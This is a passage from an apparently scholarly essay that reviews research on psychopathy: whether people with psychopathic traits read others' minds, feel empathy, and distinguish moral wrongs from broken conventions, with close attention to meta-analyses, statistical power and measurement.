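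|---|---|---|
| All | −0.126 | −0.168 to −0.083 |
| Interpersonal and affective traits | −0.130 | −0.191 to −0.069 |
| Lifestyle and antisocial traits | −0.112 | −0.192 to −0.033 |
| Tasks about thoughts and intentions | −0.146 | −0.236 to −0.056 |
| Tasks about feelings | −0.118 | −0.163 to −0.071 |
| Community samples | −0.170 | −0.218 to −0.123 |
| Prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions | −0.107 | −0.237 to 0.023 |

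The overall correlation is almost the same size as the one for faces. It is small, but it held up when Song and colleagues removed outliers, and it was nearly identical for self-report questionnaires and clinical ratings. The figure for tasks about thoughts fits poorly with the popular picture of the psychopath as a skilled liar, because a liar needs to know what his victim believes. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between tasks about feelings and tasks about thoughts, although many researchers had expected psychopathic people to be bad at working out feelings but normal at working out thoughts.

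The difference between the two groups of traits was statistically significant, but −0.130 and −0.112 are practically the same. Both correlations are negative, which counts against the idea that the charming, callous half of psychopathy comes with a talent for reading minds. Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues, however, report that the wider literature links poor cognitive empathy more often to the impulsive, antisocial half. Both accounts may group the traits too coarsely. Charm and callousness had opposite correlations with intelligence in one of the earlier meta-analyses, and if the same were true here, a combined score would hide the difference. Too few studies report the traits separately to tell.

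Many people thought that psychopathic offenders were normal at these tasks partly because the early studies were small. In 1996, Blair and colleagues compared 25 psychopathic offenders with 25 others on a story task and found no deficit. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but the meta-analysis suggests a difference only about a third as large. Song and colleagues calculated that the typical study in their pool had only a 22% chance of detecting the average effect, and that an 80% chance would require about 388 participants.

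The evidence is weakest for people with the most severe traits. In prisons and other institutions, the interval includes both zero and a deficit nearly twice the overall average. Comparison groups in prison may also read others poorly, which would shrink the difference.

### The trouble with the Eyes Test

About a quarter of Song and colleagues' results came from a single test, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such measures, describes how it works. Participants see 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around people's eyes and choose one of four words for each, such as "bored", "arrogant", "flustered" and "preoccupied". The right answer is the one experts agreed on, so the test measures whether participants agree with the experts rather than whether they know what the person in the photograph felt. Up to ten of the photographs may be so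 easy or so hard that they barely distinguish between participants.

The Eyes Test also requires a good vocabulary. Peterson and Miller (2012), in *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, gave it to 42 students along with an intelligence test and a test of memory for faces. Verbal intelligence predicted their Eyes Test scores, but memory for faces did not. The study is small, but *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* also cites a strong link with vocabulary. Low verbal ability is associated with the impulsive half of psychopathy, so people with those traits could score poorly on the Eyes Test even if they read faces well.

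The test's 36 items may not all measure the same thing. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) analyzed nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people each. Neither of the two theories about how the items should group together fit any of the datasets. *Sources of individual variability* cites a review in which 57.9% of the estimates of the test's internal consistency were below 0.70, a common minimum for research.

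The overall result does not depend on the Eyes Test. The correlation with psychopathy was −0.134 for that test and −0.122 for all other tasks. It was −0.112 for stricter tasks, which require people to represent a mental state and distinguish it from their own. Many of these stricter tasks use stories, though, so verbal ability may still affect scores.

### Emotional intelligence and Machiavellian people

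Studies of emotional intelligence cover Machiavellianism as well as psychopathy. Emotional intelligence includes perceiving emotions, understanding them, using them in decisions and managing them. Researchers measure it with ability tests, which score answers as right or wrong, or with trait questionnaires, in which people describe themselves. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) pooled 38 studies of both kinds.

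| Trait | Overall | Ability tests | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Psychopathy | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.16 |

These figures look larger than Song and colleagues' partly because Miao and colleagues corrected them for measurement error. Unreliable tests weaken a correlation, and the correction estimates what the correlation would be with perfectly reliable tests. If the reliabilities were 0.80 and 0.75, for example, an observed correlation of −0.24 would become −0.31. Even so, people who score high on Machiavellianism clearly do worse on average. Low intelligence does not explain this, since Machiavellianism is practically unrelated to intelligence.

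The average correlation for psychopathy was −0.17, but the result depends heavily on the scale. The correlation was −0.43 with the Dirty Dozen, a 12-item questionnaire for the whole dark triad, but only −0.03 with the PCL-R, the clinical instrument, and 0.05 with the original Psychopathic Personality Inventory. Miao and colleagues suggest that the Dirty Dozen gives a strong link because its scores correlate closely with callousness.

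A low score for emotional intelligence also does not prove that someone reads others badly, because part of the score depends on how well they manage emotions. A cynical person may know that a friend is hurt and still choose an unhelpful way to deal with it.

Being able to take another person's perspective is also different from wanting to. People taking a test are all asked to work out what someone thinks, and they have the same reason to try. In everyday life, people decide for themselves when it is worth the effort. Anna, who let her colleague Ben take the blame for her mistake, might be mediocre at reading faces and still spend the whole evening working out what Ben suspects, whom he might tell and what the manager would believe. Another colleague, more perceptive but with nothing to hide, would not bother. Anna would then be better prepared than that other colleague, despite scoring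 lower on a test.

Szabó (2019) concludes in her doctoral dissertation, *Behind the Mask of Manipulation*, that Machiavellian people are motivated to take the perspective of others and have an advanced understanding of manipulation, while psychopathy goes with limited understanding. This fits the image of a patient schemer, and it is compatible with low emotional intelligence if the understanding is limited to manipulation. But it is too little evidence to establish a special skill, particularly as Machiavellianism questionnaires mostly pick out callous and cynical people. A useful experiment would pay people for correct answers on half of the trials. If Machiavellian people mainly lack interest when nothing is at stake, payment should improve their performance more than other people's.

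Motivation may matter in psychopathy too. The 2025 meta-analysis on faces cites a study by Mowle and colleagues in which people with high psychopathy scores spent less time looking at emotional faces but recognized them as accurately as others. Studies of "predatory perception" test whether people high in psychopathy are better at spotting potential victims. Brooks, Fritzon and Watt tested 115 adults on their memory for characters who differed in gender, emotion and success. Psychopathy was related to recall of the unsuccessful character but not of gender or emotion. With several comparisons in a sample this size, one positive result could easily be due to chance.

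### Whether cognitive empathy is intact

As a group, psychopathic people are roughly normal at reading emotions and thoughts, and certainly not superior. They do slightly worse on most kinds of task, so their cognitive empathy is not strictly intact, although writers on psychopathy often say that it is and that only affective empathy is missing. But "impaired" would be just as misleading. Someone two standard deviations above average on psychopathy would be expected to score about a quarter of a standard deviation below average on theory of mind, which is still better than about 40% of people. Song and colleagues compare their correlation of −0.126 with effects of 0.28 for major depression and around 0.5 for schizophrenia. Nobody thinks the deficit in depression makes people callous, so one less than half as large can hardly explain the callousness of psychopathic people.

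Song and colleagues suggest that people who are average or slightly poor at reading others may still manipulate them by relying on assumptions about what others think, or on shallow flattery. Much manipulation needs little insight into the particular victim. For example, a man who tells every new acquaintance that his wallet was stolen needs only a few of them to lend him money. The PCL-R also gives points for being manipulative, whether or not the manipulation succeeds.

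Most psychopathic people appear able to see that a crying colleague is miserable, and for the philosophical question that ability matters more than a few points on a difficult test. Ignorance of what others feel is therefore not a good general explanation of how psychopathic people treat them, though it may explain some of what those with the lowest scores do. The tests also measure only what people can notice when a researcher tells them to look, which may be much more than they notice on their own.

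## Whether people with psychopathic traits feel for others

Philosophical arguments from psychopathy depend on there being people who can see that a colleague is miserable and feel nothing about it. Most psychopathic people can see the misery, and the usual clinical view since Cleckley has been that they feel nothing about it.

Two large reviews disagree about whether people with psychopathic traits have less empathy. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) pooled 72 articles with 15,016 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits had less empathy. *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 studies with 5,711 participants and found little sign of a deficit.

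### What people say about their own empathy

Burghart and Mier included only studies that used the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, an empathy questionnaire in which respondents rate how well statements describe them. It has separate scales for empathic concern, perspective-taking, personal distress and absorption in fiction. Psychopathy correlated −0.31 with the total score (confidence interval −0.39 to −0.23), −0.29 with empathic concern, −0.22 with perspective-taking and −0.14 with personal distress.

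The first three correlations are moderate by the standards of the field. With a correlation of −0.29, we would expect someone two standard deviations above average on psychopathy to score 0.58 standard deviations below average on concern. About 28% of people score lower than that.

A larger meta-analysis, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), had similar results. It combined 477 records with 142,692 participants and included performance tests as well as questionnaires. Groups high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations below comparison groups on affective empathy and 0.22 below them on cognitive empathy. Antisocial groups, such as offenders, had a larger gap in cognitive empathy (0.43) than in affective empathy (0.11). Low affective empathy therefore seems to go with psychopathy more than with crime in general.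 However, Campos and colleagues counted both empathic concern and personal distress as affective empathy, although a person can have one without the other.

Most of this evidence is self-reported, and some people may not know how much they feel for others. Burghart and Mier also found a correlation of 0.21 between psychopathy and alexithymia, which is difficulty in recognizing and describing one's own feelings. Someone who can't tell whether he is sad can't reliably report how often he feels sorry for others.

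### Questionnaires and clinical ratings

The averages hide large differences between psychopathy measures. The table gives Burghart and Mier's correlations between self-reported empathic concern and the parts of four measures. One of these, the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, is a questionnaire with scales for meanness, boldness and disinhibition.

| Psychopathy measure | Part | Correlation with empathic concern |
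|---|---|---|
| Levenson scale (self-report) | Primary psychopathy | −0.49 |
| | Secondary psychopathy | −0.23 |
| Psychopathic Personality Inventory (self-report) | Coldheartedness | −0.51 |
| | Self-centered impulsivity | −0.11 |
| | Fearless dominance | 0.03 |
| Triarchic Psychopathy Measure (self-report) | Meanness | −0.62 |
| | Disinhibition | −0.17 |
| | Boldness | −0.14 |
| Psychopathy Checklist (trained rater) | Factor 1 | −0.02 |
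| | Factor 2 | 0.02 |

The correlations are strongest for the scales that ask about callousness, so the −0.62 for meanness comes partly from asking the same thing twice.

In studies that used Hare's checklist, the correlation disappears. This finding is based on only six results, and the interval for Factor 1 runs from −0.29 to 0.26, so a moderate link could still exist. But Larsen and colleagues reviewed only studies that used the checklist, and for those studies the two reviews hardly conflict. Burghart and Mier also found no difference between community samples and samples from prisons and clinics after accounting for gender and the type of psychopathy measure. The disagreement therefore more likely comes from how researchers measure psychopathy than from the prison setting.

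The averages also combine people who react to suffering in opposite ways. Boldness correlated −0.54 with personal distress, but self-centered impulsivity correlated 0.20 with it. A bold person tends to stay calm when a colleague cries, and a self-centered, impulsive one tends to get slightly more upset than most people, but neither reaction shows whether they care about the colleague.

### What 1,490 null results show

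Larsen and colleagues counted how many results were statistically significant rather than calculating an average, because around half of the data for an average would have been missing or guessed. More than a third of the studies left out statistics that a meta-analysis needs, and over a fifth of all test results were unreported. Of the 1,672 results they counted, 182 were significant and 1,490 (89%) were not.

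A count like this is weak evidence that there is no deficit. Suppose the true correlation between psychopathy and low empathy is 0.2, and a study tests 60 people. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, and the study has only a 33% chance of finding one that large. Ten such studies would on average produce about three significant results and seven nulls, and someone who counted them would conclude that there was probably no link. A meta-analysis of the same ten studies, with 600 people in total, would almost certainly detect it.

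The count still gives some indication of how large a deficit could be. The 66 studies averaged about 87 participants. With studies of that size, about 80% of results would be significant if the true correlation were 0.3 throughout, and 46% if it were 0.2. Larsen and colleagues found that 11% were significant, which is what a true correlation of about 0.08 would produce. Chance alone would produce 5%.

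This estimate is rough because the studies differ in size and many of the results concern emotion recognition rather than feeling for others. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.3 among people rated with the checklist.

Larsen and colleagues also argue that small samples don't explain the null results. If a deficit exists, larger studies should find it more often. With a true correlation of 0.2, a study of 60 people would give a null result 67% of the time and a study of 200 people only 19% of the time. But high-powered studies in the review had slightly more nulls (89.3%) than low-powered ones (81.5%). They suspect that many of the positive findings are false and come from trying several analyses until one gives a positive result.

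This is a serious point against a large deficit but less decisive against a small one, because large studies may also report more side results, such as separate figures for each emotion, which would add to the null results. Even in the high-powered studies, about twice as many results were significant as would be expected by chance.

The null results also conflict with clinicians' ratings. A person usually can't get a very high score on the checklist unless a trained rater judges that he lacks empathy. If he then does as well as anyone else on empathy tests, either the rating or the test results are wrong. Larsen and colleagues mainly doubt the ratings. They cite research in which clinicians had trouble scoring lack of remorse and empathy reliably, and they argue that courts should not infer a lack of empathy from a high score. But they also acknowledge that many of the tests are of doubtful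 or unknown validity. Tests that don't measure empathy well could miss a real difference between groups.

### 804 men in prison

The most useful recent study, *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026), combines a clinical rating of psychopathy with a large sample. It assessed 804 American prisoners with the PCL-R and with questionnaire scales for empathic concern and perspective-taking. Men with higher Factor 1 scores reported less concern, while those with higher Factor 2 scores reported less concern and less perspective-taking. Once the analysis accounted for the overlap between the two questionnaire scales, Factor 1 predicted only low concern and Factor 2 only low perspective-taking.

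Radecki and colleagues also compared the 178 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with the 289 who scored 20 or less. The high scorers reported less concern, even after adjustment for age, IQ, race, substance use and perspective-taking. The difference in perspective-taking disappeared after adjustment for concern. The average IQ was 100.0 in the high group and 98.6 in the low group, so lower intelligence does not explain the high scorers' lower concern. By their own account, at least, the high scorers are close to the people that the philosophical arguments describe.

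The result could reflect a small deficit, since a study of 804 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of only 0.10. A small negative correlation could explain why Radecki and colleagues found a link, why the six earlier checklist results averaged out near zero and why only 11% of the results in Larsen and colleagues' review were significant. The comparison between high and low scorers also leaves out the 337 men in the middle, which makes the difference look larger than it is across the whole group.

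The prisoners still reported their own concern for others, and Radecki and colleagues warn that they may want to look good or may not know themselves well. The PCL-R also depends partly on self-report, because the rater has interviewed the man and heard how he talks about his victims.

PsyPost's *Researchers map the specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities*, a news report on another study, describes a similar division between traits. Callous people reported sharing others' feelings less and being less concerned for them. Egocentric people reported less concern but could still share feelings, and antisocial people mainly had trouble with cognitive empathy. Two independent findings of this kind are a good reason to ask which traits go with which part of empathy, rather than whether "psychopaths" lack it.

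### Responses to other people's pain

Bodily responses don't depend on what people say about themselves. In 1997, Blair and colleagues measured how much 18 psychopathic men and 18 men without psychopathy sweated while looking at pictures. The psychopathic men sweated less than the other men when they saw people in distress, but not when they saw threatening or neutral pictures.

This fits Blair's theory that psychopathic people don't experience the distress of others as a punishment. But with two groups of 18, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of at least almost one standard deviation, so it may have missed that the psychopathic men also responded less to threats. Sweating also shows only that a picture affected someone, not whether they felt sympathy, disgust or fascination.

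Brain scans can be more specific, because some regions respond both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. Burghart and Mier describe an experiment by Decety and colleagues in which 121 prisoners looked at painful situations, such as a hand caught in a door, and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. Psychopathic men activated fewer brain regions than the others, but only when they imagined someone else in pain, so they seemed to understand their own pain well enough.

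Meffert and colleagues (2013) tested whether psychopathic people can respond more strongly if they try. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while the men watched short films of hands touching each other, some affectionately and some painfully. At first the offenders showed less activity than the other men in brain regions that people use when they have such experiences themselves. When the researchers then told the men to try to feel with the people in the films, the difference between the groups became much smaller.

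A smaller experiment by Arbuckle and Shane, also described by Burghart and Mier, had a similar result. When 22 men and women on parole tried to feel more concern for people pictured in pain, brain areas linked to affective empathy became more active, including in those with high PCL-R scores.

These experiments don't fit together perfectly, because Decety and colleagues' prisoners were also following an instruction, and the psychopathic men still responded less. One possible explanation is that people can "imagine this happening to someone else" without feeling anything, whereas "feel with them" is an instruction to feel. Another is chance, since Meffert and colleagues' groups were so small that the study would probably have missed the difference even if the offenders' responses had stayed half a standard deviation below normal.

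The experiments are evidence that psychopathic people can share a feeling to some extent when they try, but they provide much less evidence about whether these people feel empathic concern. Someone can deliberately picture a crushed finger, and so activate the brain regions for pain, without caring about the person who is hurt.

### What brain scans have found overall

Brain research has not consistently located a lack of empathy in psychopaths, although many people believe it has. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed 101 scanning studies of a region behind the forehead that several theories connect with empathy and moral decisions. Of 1,573 tests, 85.4% found no relation with psychopathy, and the positive findings were scattered across the region.

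Counting null results has the same weakness here, and studies with more power found marginally fewer of them, as one would expect if some of the effects are real. The studies also used many tasks that had nothing to do with empathy. The review is evidence against a consistent abnormality in this region, but psychopathic people could feel less for others even without one.

Selective citation is one reason the case for a "psychopathic brain" looks stronger than it is. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava et al., 2021) compared 38 studies of brain structure with 45 reviews that summarized such studies. Null results made up 64% of the results in the original studies but only 9% of those in the reviews.

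The reviews underreported null results for the amygdala, which is central to Blair's theory. Of the 13 amygdala results in the original studies, six were null, meaning they showed no difference. The reviews mentioned amygdala findings 116 times, but only three of those mentions were of null results. A reader who relied on the reviews would think that nearly every study had found something wrong with the amygdala.

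Griffiths, Jalava and Larsen worked on all three of the skeptical reviews, so the reviews are not independent. But a study by a separate group, Radecki and colleagues, also shows how unsettled the field is. Earlier work had mostly found less gray matter in psychopathic people. In this much larger sample, highly psychopathic men had a larger cortical surface area. Neither the area nor the thickness of the cortex was related to how much empathy the men reported.

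### Inability, disinclination and inattention

If Anna sees Ben crying over a mistake she made and feels nothing, there could be several reasons. She may be unable to feel for him. She may be able to but prefer not to, because feeling for him would make her evening unpleasant and might lead her to confess. Or she may be so busy working out what the manager knows that she hardly notices Ben's misery.

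Psychologists distinguish the *capacity* for empathy, what a person can feel under favorable conditions, from the *propensity*, how readily they feel it without prompting. Questionnaires like the one in Burghart and Mier's meta-analysis mostly measure propensity, because they ask what people usually do. Experiments that instruct people to empathize come closer to measuring capacity. A person could honestly report little concern on a questionnaire and still respond normally in a brain scanner when asked to empathize.

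Several findings suggest that people with psychopathic traits can empathize but are not inclined to. Dolan (2019), in *Psychopathic individuals have the ability to empathize, they just don't like to*, describes research by Petri Kajonius and a colleague in which people with dark triad traits had no apparent impairment in their ability to empathize but were not inclined to use it. The research studied ordinary people with these traits, so it provides little evidence about severe psychopathy. Meffert and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to severe cases.

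Burghart and Mier discuss the possibility that psychopathic people have an unusually narrow focus of attention. While they pursue a goal, they may shut out everything that doesn't serve it, including a victim's distress. If that is right, a study that makes empathy part of the goal should find little or no deficit. Burghart and Mier say nobody has tested this yet.

A low propensity to feel for others can cause harm, and it may not be a free choice. Someone who has to make an effort to feel for others will usually not do so when it would stop him from hurting them. If empathy took this much effort in childhood, he may also have missed thousands of small occasions on which other children learn that hurting people feels bad. Being able to empathize on request in a laboratory as an adult does not make up for that missed learning.

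The difference between capacity and propensity is important to the philosophical question because a person who can feel for others, even if he rarely does, has some firsthand idea of why their suffering matters. If he makes good moral judgments, they may still depend on that experience. Only someone who made good moral judgments and had never been able to feel for others would show that moral judgment can develop without it.

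The evidence also points to reduced empathy, not an absence of it. With Campos and colleagues' difference of 0.40 standard deviations, about a third of the people in the high-psychopathy groups would have more affective empathy than the average person in the comparison groups. Nearly all of this research is about suffering, and someone who is unmoved by a friend's grief might still enjoy her good news. *The Asymmetry of Psychopathy's Association with Negative and Positive Empathy* points out that researchers have neglected whether psychopathic people share the happiness of others.

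An average can hide a small group of people who feel nothing for anyone, and such people would be the best test of the philosophers' claims. Questionnaires can't identify them, because even the lowest score only means that someone rejects every statement about being sympathetic. To find them, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly, using bodily measures as well as questions, and look for those who never respond to another person's pain, even when they try to.

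## Telling moral wrongs from broken conventions

A person who rarely feels empathy for others may still know which acts are wrong. The best-known test of that knowledge compares acts such as hitting a child with acts such as wearing pajamas to school. Both break a rule, but most people think hitting a child would be wrong even if no rule forbade it. For years, psychopathic people's failure on this test was the main evidence that they lack moral understanding.

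### How the task works

Elliot Turiel, an American developmental psychologist, designed the moral/conventional task in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he doubted his teacher Lawrence Kohlberg's view that young children understand "wrong" to mean little more than "punished".

Participants hear short stories in which someone breaks a rule, and say whether each act was wrong, how serious it was and why. They also say whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority, such as a teacher, allowed it. Many versions also ask whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. People pass if they judge harmful acts to be more serious than breaches of convention and think their wrongness depends less on permission.

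Most children can tell moral wrongs from broken conventions by the age of four. They say that pushing someone off a swing is wrong because it hurts, and that it would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. They say that chewing gum in class is fine if the teacher allows it. Autistic children can generally make this distinction too.

Turiel borrowed his criteria from philosophers such as Alan Gewirth, who held that an institution's permission does not free people from a moral obligation. On this view, someone who thinks hitting is wrong only because the school forbids it has learned a rule without understanding what is wrong with hitting. Anna, for example, would show moral understanding if she saw that it would be wrong to let Ben take the blame for her mistake even if their manager approved. An adult who could not see this would lack an understanding that most four-year-olds have.

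### Blair's theory and his unexpected result

Blair expected psychopathic adults to fail the task because of his theory that other people's distress teaches children not to hurt them. Many social animals break off an attack when their opponent shows submission. Blair proposed that humans have a similar "violence inhibition mechanism", which another person's distress sets off. After a child has made a playmate cry often enough, just thinking about hitting feels bad. Nobody cries when a child wears pajamas to school, so thinking about that stays neutral. The child therefore comes to see hitting as bad in itself, and wearing pajamas to school as bad only because a rule forbids it.

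In this account, a child learns the lesson from the victim rather than from a parent or teacher. Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, cite research on child development to reject the idea that children become moral because adults punish them. If they are right, a child who lacks the mechanism could learn from punishment that hitting is forbidden, but not that hitting is a different kind of wrong from chewing gum.

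Blair tested the theory in 1995 on ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic men. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes his participants as patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder". He expected the psychopathic men to treat moral wrongs as broken conventions and say, for instance, that hitting would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it.

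The psychopathic men did fail to separate the two kinds of act, but in the opposite direction. They said the conventional acts, like the moral wrongs, would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them. When explaining why an act was wrong, they mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other men did.

According to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013), Blair's explanation is that the psychopathic men wanted to be released and tried to look reformed by taking every rule seriously. This explanation is incomplete, because the non-psychopathic patients also had a reason to look reformed, and they still distinguished moral from conventional rules. Blair has to assume that the psychopathic men overdid it because they could not tell which rules mattered more. That is possible, but the opposite result would have supported his theory more directly, and it is a weakness that the theory can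 accommodate both. Levy mentions a simpler reading, that psychopathic people regard all rules as moral.

The study was also small. With ten men in each group, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Even if the deficit is real, it is probably smaller than it looked in such a small study.

A later study using the same task with 115 adolescent offenders only partly confirmed the result. The 45 with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional acts as well as the others when the ordinary rules applied, but did worse than the 31 with medium scores when the story removed the rule. If psychopathy caused the problem, the high scorers should have differed most from the low scorers, but the difference the study reported was from the medium group. The high scorers also tended to see both kinds of act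 as more permissible, whereas Blair's patients had been unusually strict.

### Removing the reward for strictness

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that participants could not look good by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of acts, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to say which ones.

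Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but IQ and some of the checklist's facets, which are narrower groups of traits, did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) acknowledged the same year that the classic finding "may be subject to revision" in light of this study.

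The null result is stronger evidence than Blair's positive one because its sample was five times as large, but it does not rule out a modest deficit. If the true correlation between psychopathy and performance were −0.2, a study of 109 people would have only about a 55% chance of detecting it.

According to Levy, prisoners with higher scores on the affective facet, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, did somewhat worse. Chance alone will produce at least one significant result in nearly one in five studies that test four facets separately. But Blair's theory predicts a deficit tied to this facet, so dismissing the finding as a fluke would be a mistake. Such a deficit could easily disappear in a total score that also counts impulsiveness and crime.

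Levy also reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance. That would imply a correlation of about 0.73, which is surprisingly high for a task that most four-year-olds can do in its simple form. The figure may include other variables, but even a much weaker link would mean that a low score need not reflect a lack of empathy.

Levy has two objections to the forced choice. One is that it makes the task easier, because participants know how many acts belong in each group. This improves guessing only slightly. Suppose a prisoner has to sort ten acts, five of each kind, and is sure of four moral and three conventional ones. If he guesses the other three by tossing a coin, he will get 8.5 right on average. If he knows that exactly one of them is moral and picks it at random, he will get about 8.7. Participants probably benefit more from learning that there is a distinction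 to look for.

Levy's more serious objection is that the participants had to judge what normal people would consider wrong, instead of giving their own view. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids without believing that anyone should avoid them. Similarly, a psychopathic prisoner might know how other people use the word "wrong" without thinking that hurting someone is wrong. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist.

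This limits what a good score can prove, but the original task has the same limitation, because an intelligent amoralist could pass it by giving the answers he knows people expect. To find out what psychopathic people believe, researchers would have to ask about both their own views and society's, and compare the answers. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that did this with moral dilemmas, asking some participants what they found acceptable themselves and others what society would accept. The results suggest that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. Levy's distinction therefore seems real, but psychopathic people may also understand society's standards imperfectly.

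### Causing fear and causing injury

If Blair is right about distress, psychopathic people should have the most trouble with wrongs whose main harm is emotional. Everybody learns not to injure people, so a person could condemn an injury by applying that rule. It takes more understanding to see what is wrong with a threat that causes no physical injury. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) quotes a psychopathic sex offender who knew that his victims were frightened but did not really understand it, because he had been frightened himself and had not found it unpleasant.

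Cardinale and Marsh first asked 40 students and other volunteers how acceptable it would be to say things like "You better watch your back". People with higher psychopathy scores found such frightening remarks more acceptable (*r* = 0.35). Psychopathy was not significantly related to how much weight they gave to harm on a separate questionnaire (*r* = −0.13). With 40 people, two such correlations can easily differ by chance, and the two measures used very different kinds of question, so these results do not show that fear matters more than harm.

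They then wrote stories that differed only in their outcome. In one of them, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock at him. You either knock him unconscious or miss on purpose, and he either sees the rock coming or doesn't. If you miss, he is unhurt, and he is frightened only if he sees the rock.

Cardinale and Marsh gave these stories to two groups, of 39 and 51 people, and divided each at its median psychopathy score. People in the upper and lower halves condemned injuring the stranger about equally, compared with the harmless version in which he is missed and notices nothing. But only people in the lower half judged frightening him significantly worse than the harmless version. Both halves gave similar ratings of how frightened he would be, so the upper half recognized his fear but didn't count it against the act.

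Blair's theory predicts this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. When Cardinale and Marsh used people's actual scores instead of dividing them into halves, psychopathy had no significant linear relation to judgments about causing fear alone. They argue that high scorers may reason differently, in which case a straight line would not fit. An overall test with the actual scores supported the predicted pattern in both groups. But dividing people at the median can separate those with nearly the same score, and the direct comparison between halves narrowly missed significance in the second group (*p* = 0.052).

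In the second group, accepting fear was linked to impulsive antisociality (*r* = 0.38), which also fits poorly with Blair's theory because the theory would lead us to expect a link with coldheartedness. Of the 90 people who judged the stories, 67 were women, most of them young and from a university community, while Blair's theory was meant to explain violent offenders.

### The same answers with different brain activity

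Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, tested whether psychopathic people use an unusual process to reach the right moral answers. They scanned the brains of 88 male prisoners, 28 of whom scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, while the men watched short scenes of people hurting or helping each other. The men answered "Was this inside?" for half of the session, when the harm was irrelevant to the question, and "Was it wrong?" for the other half.

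Psychopathic men answered both questions about as accurately as the others, but their brain activity differed. When judging whether an act was wrong, men higher in psychopathy had less activity in the amygdala and in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in directing attention. When they judged only where the scene took place, the differences appeared mostly in other regions. During both tasks, their amygdala activity was also less closely coordinated with activity in several other regions. Yoder and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people do not automatically treat harm as important and may rely on more deliberate thinking.

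A man who works out that an act is wrong without reacting to it would resemble Levy's amoralist, but the scans are not good evidence that such men exist. Yoder and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold without the usual correction for testing thousands of points in the brain, and they found some regions more active in psychopathic men and others less active. Earlier brain research on psychopathy has produced many similarly scattered findings.

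Equal accuracy does not prove equal understanding either. Hurting a person in a simple scene is easy to recognize as wrong, and the men did not have to say whether permission would make it right. The comparison between high and low scorers also had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The study is evidence that psychopathic men can recognize obvious wrongs, which is compatible with Blair's theory.

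### Does the task measure moral understanding?

Many critics doubt that the distinction is as important as Turiel thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers he borrowed from never agreed on what makes a judgment moral, and he did not settle their dispute. If morality consists of God's commands, for example, then it depends on authority, and a believer who fails the task for that reason is not confused about right and wrong.

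One defense of the task is that its criteria go together in practice. Across many studies, people have judged typical harmful acts to be serious, independent of authority and wrong everywhere, and have judged typical conventional acts differently. Psychologists might therefore have discovered a real kind of judgment without first agreeing on a definition, much as chemists discovered what gold is.

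But an act can meet some of the criteria and not others. Levy points out that pinching someone hurts but is less serious than parking across a freeway entrance at rush hour, and that a boxer can waive his right not to be punched. Most studies avoided such cases by asking about simple events at school. Blair also used school stories with his participants, who included murderers. When researchers asked ordinary adults about whipping, slavery and other adult wrongs, their answers differed sharply from Turiel's pattern. Other researchers have disputed the methods of those studies, so the question is still open.

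People also treat some apparently harmless acts as wrong regardless of authority. In a study by Richard Shweder and colleagues, Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish several times a week. Turiel replied that they believed it did harm, because the fish would arouse her and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. Jonathan Haidt therefore asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts meant to be harmless, such as eating the family dog after a car had killed it, and whether anyone was hurt. Many participants still treated these acts as moral wrongs. Poorer people did so more than richer people in all three cities he studied, and the difference between rich and poor was larger than the difference between cities.

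Even American college students have judged that a breach of etiquette would be wrong whatever the authorities said, though not that it would be wrong everywhere. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, also found that people who tend to question their intuitive answers to problems treat fewer kinds of acts as moral wrongs. Someone who treats every breach as a moral wrong may therefore have ordinary feelings for others but seldom question their intuitions.

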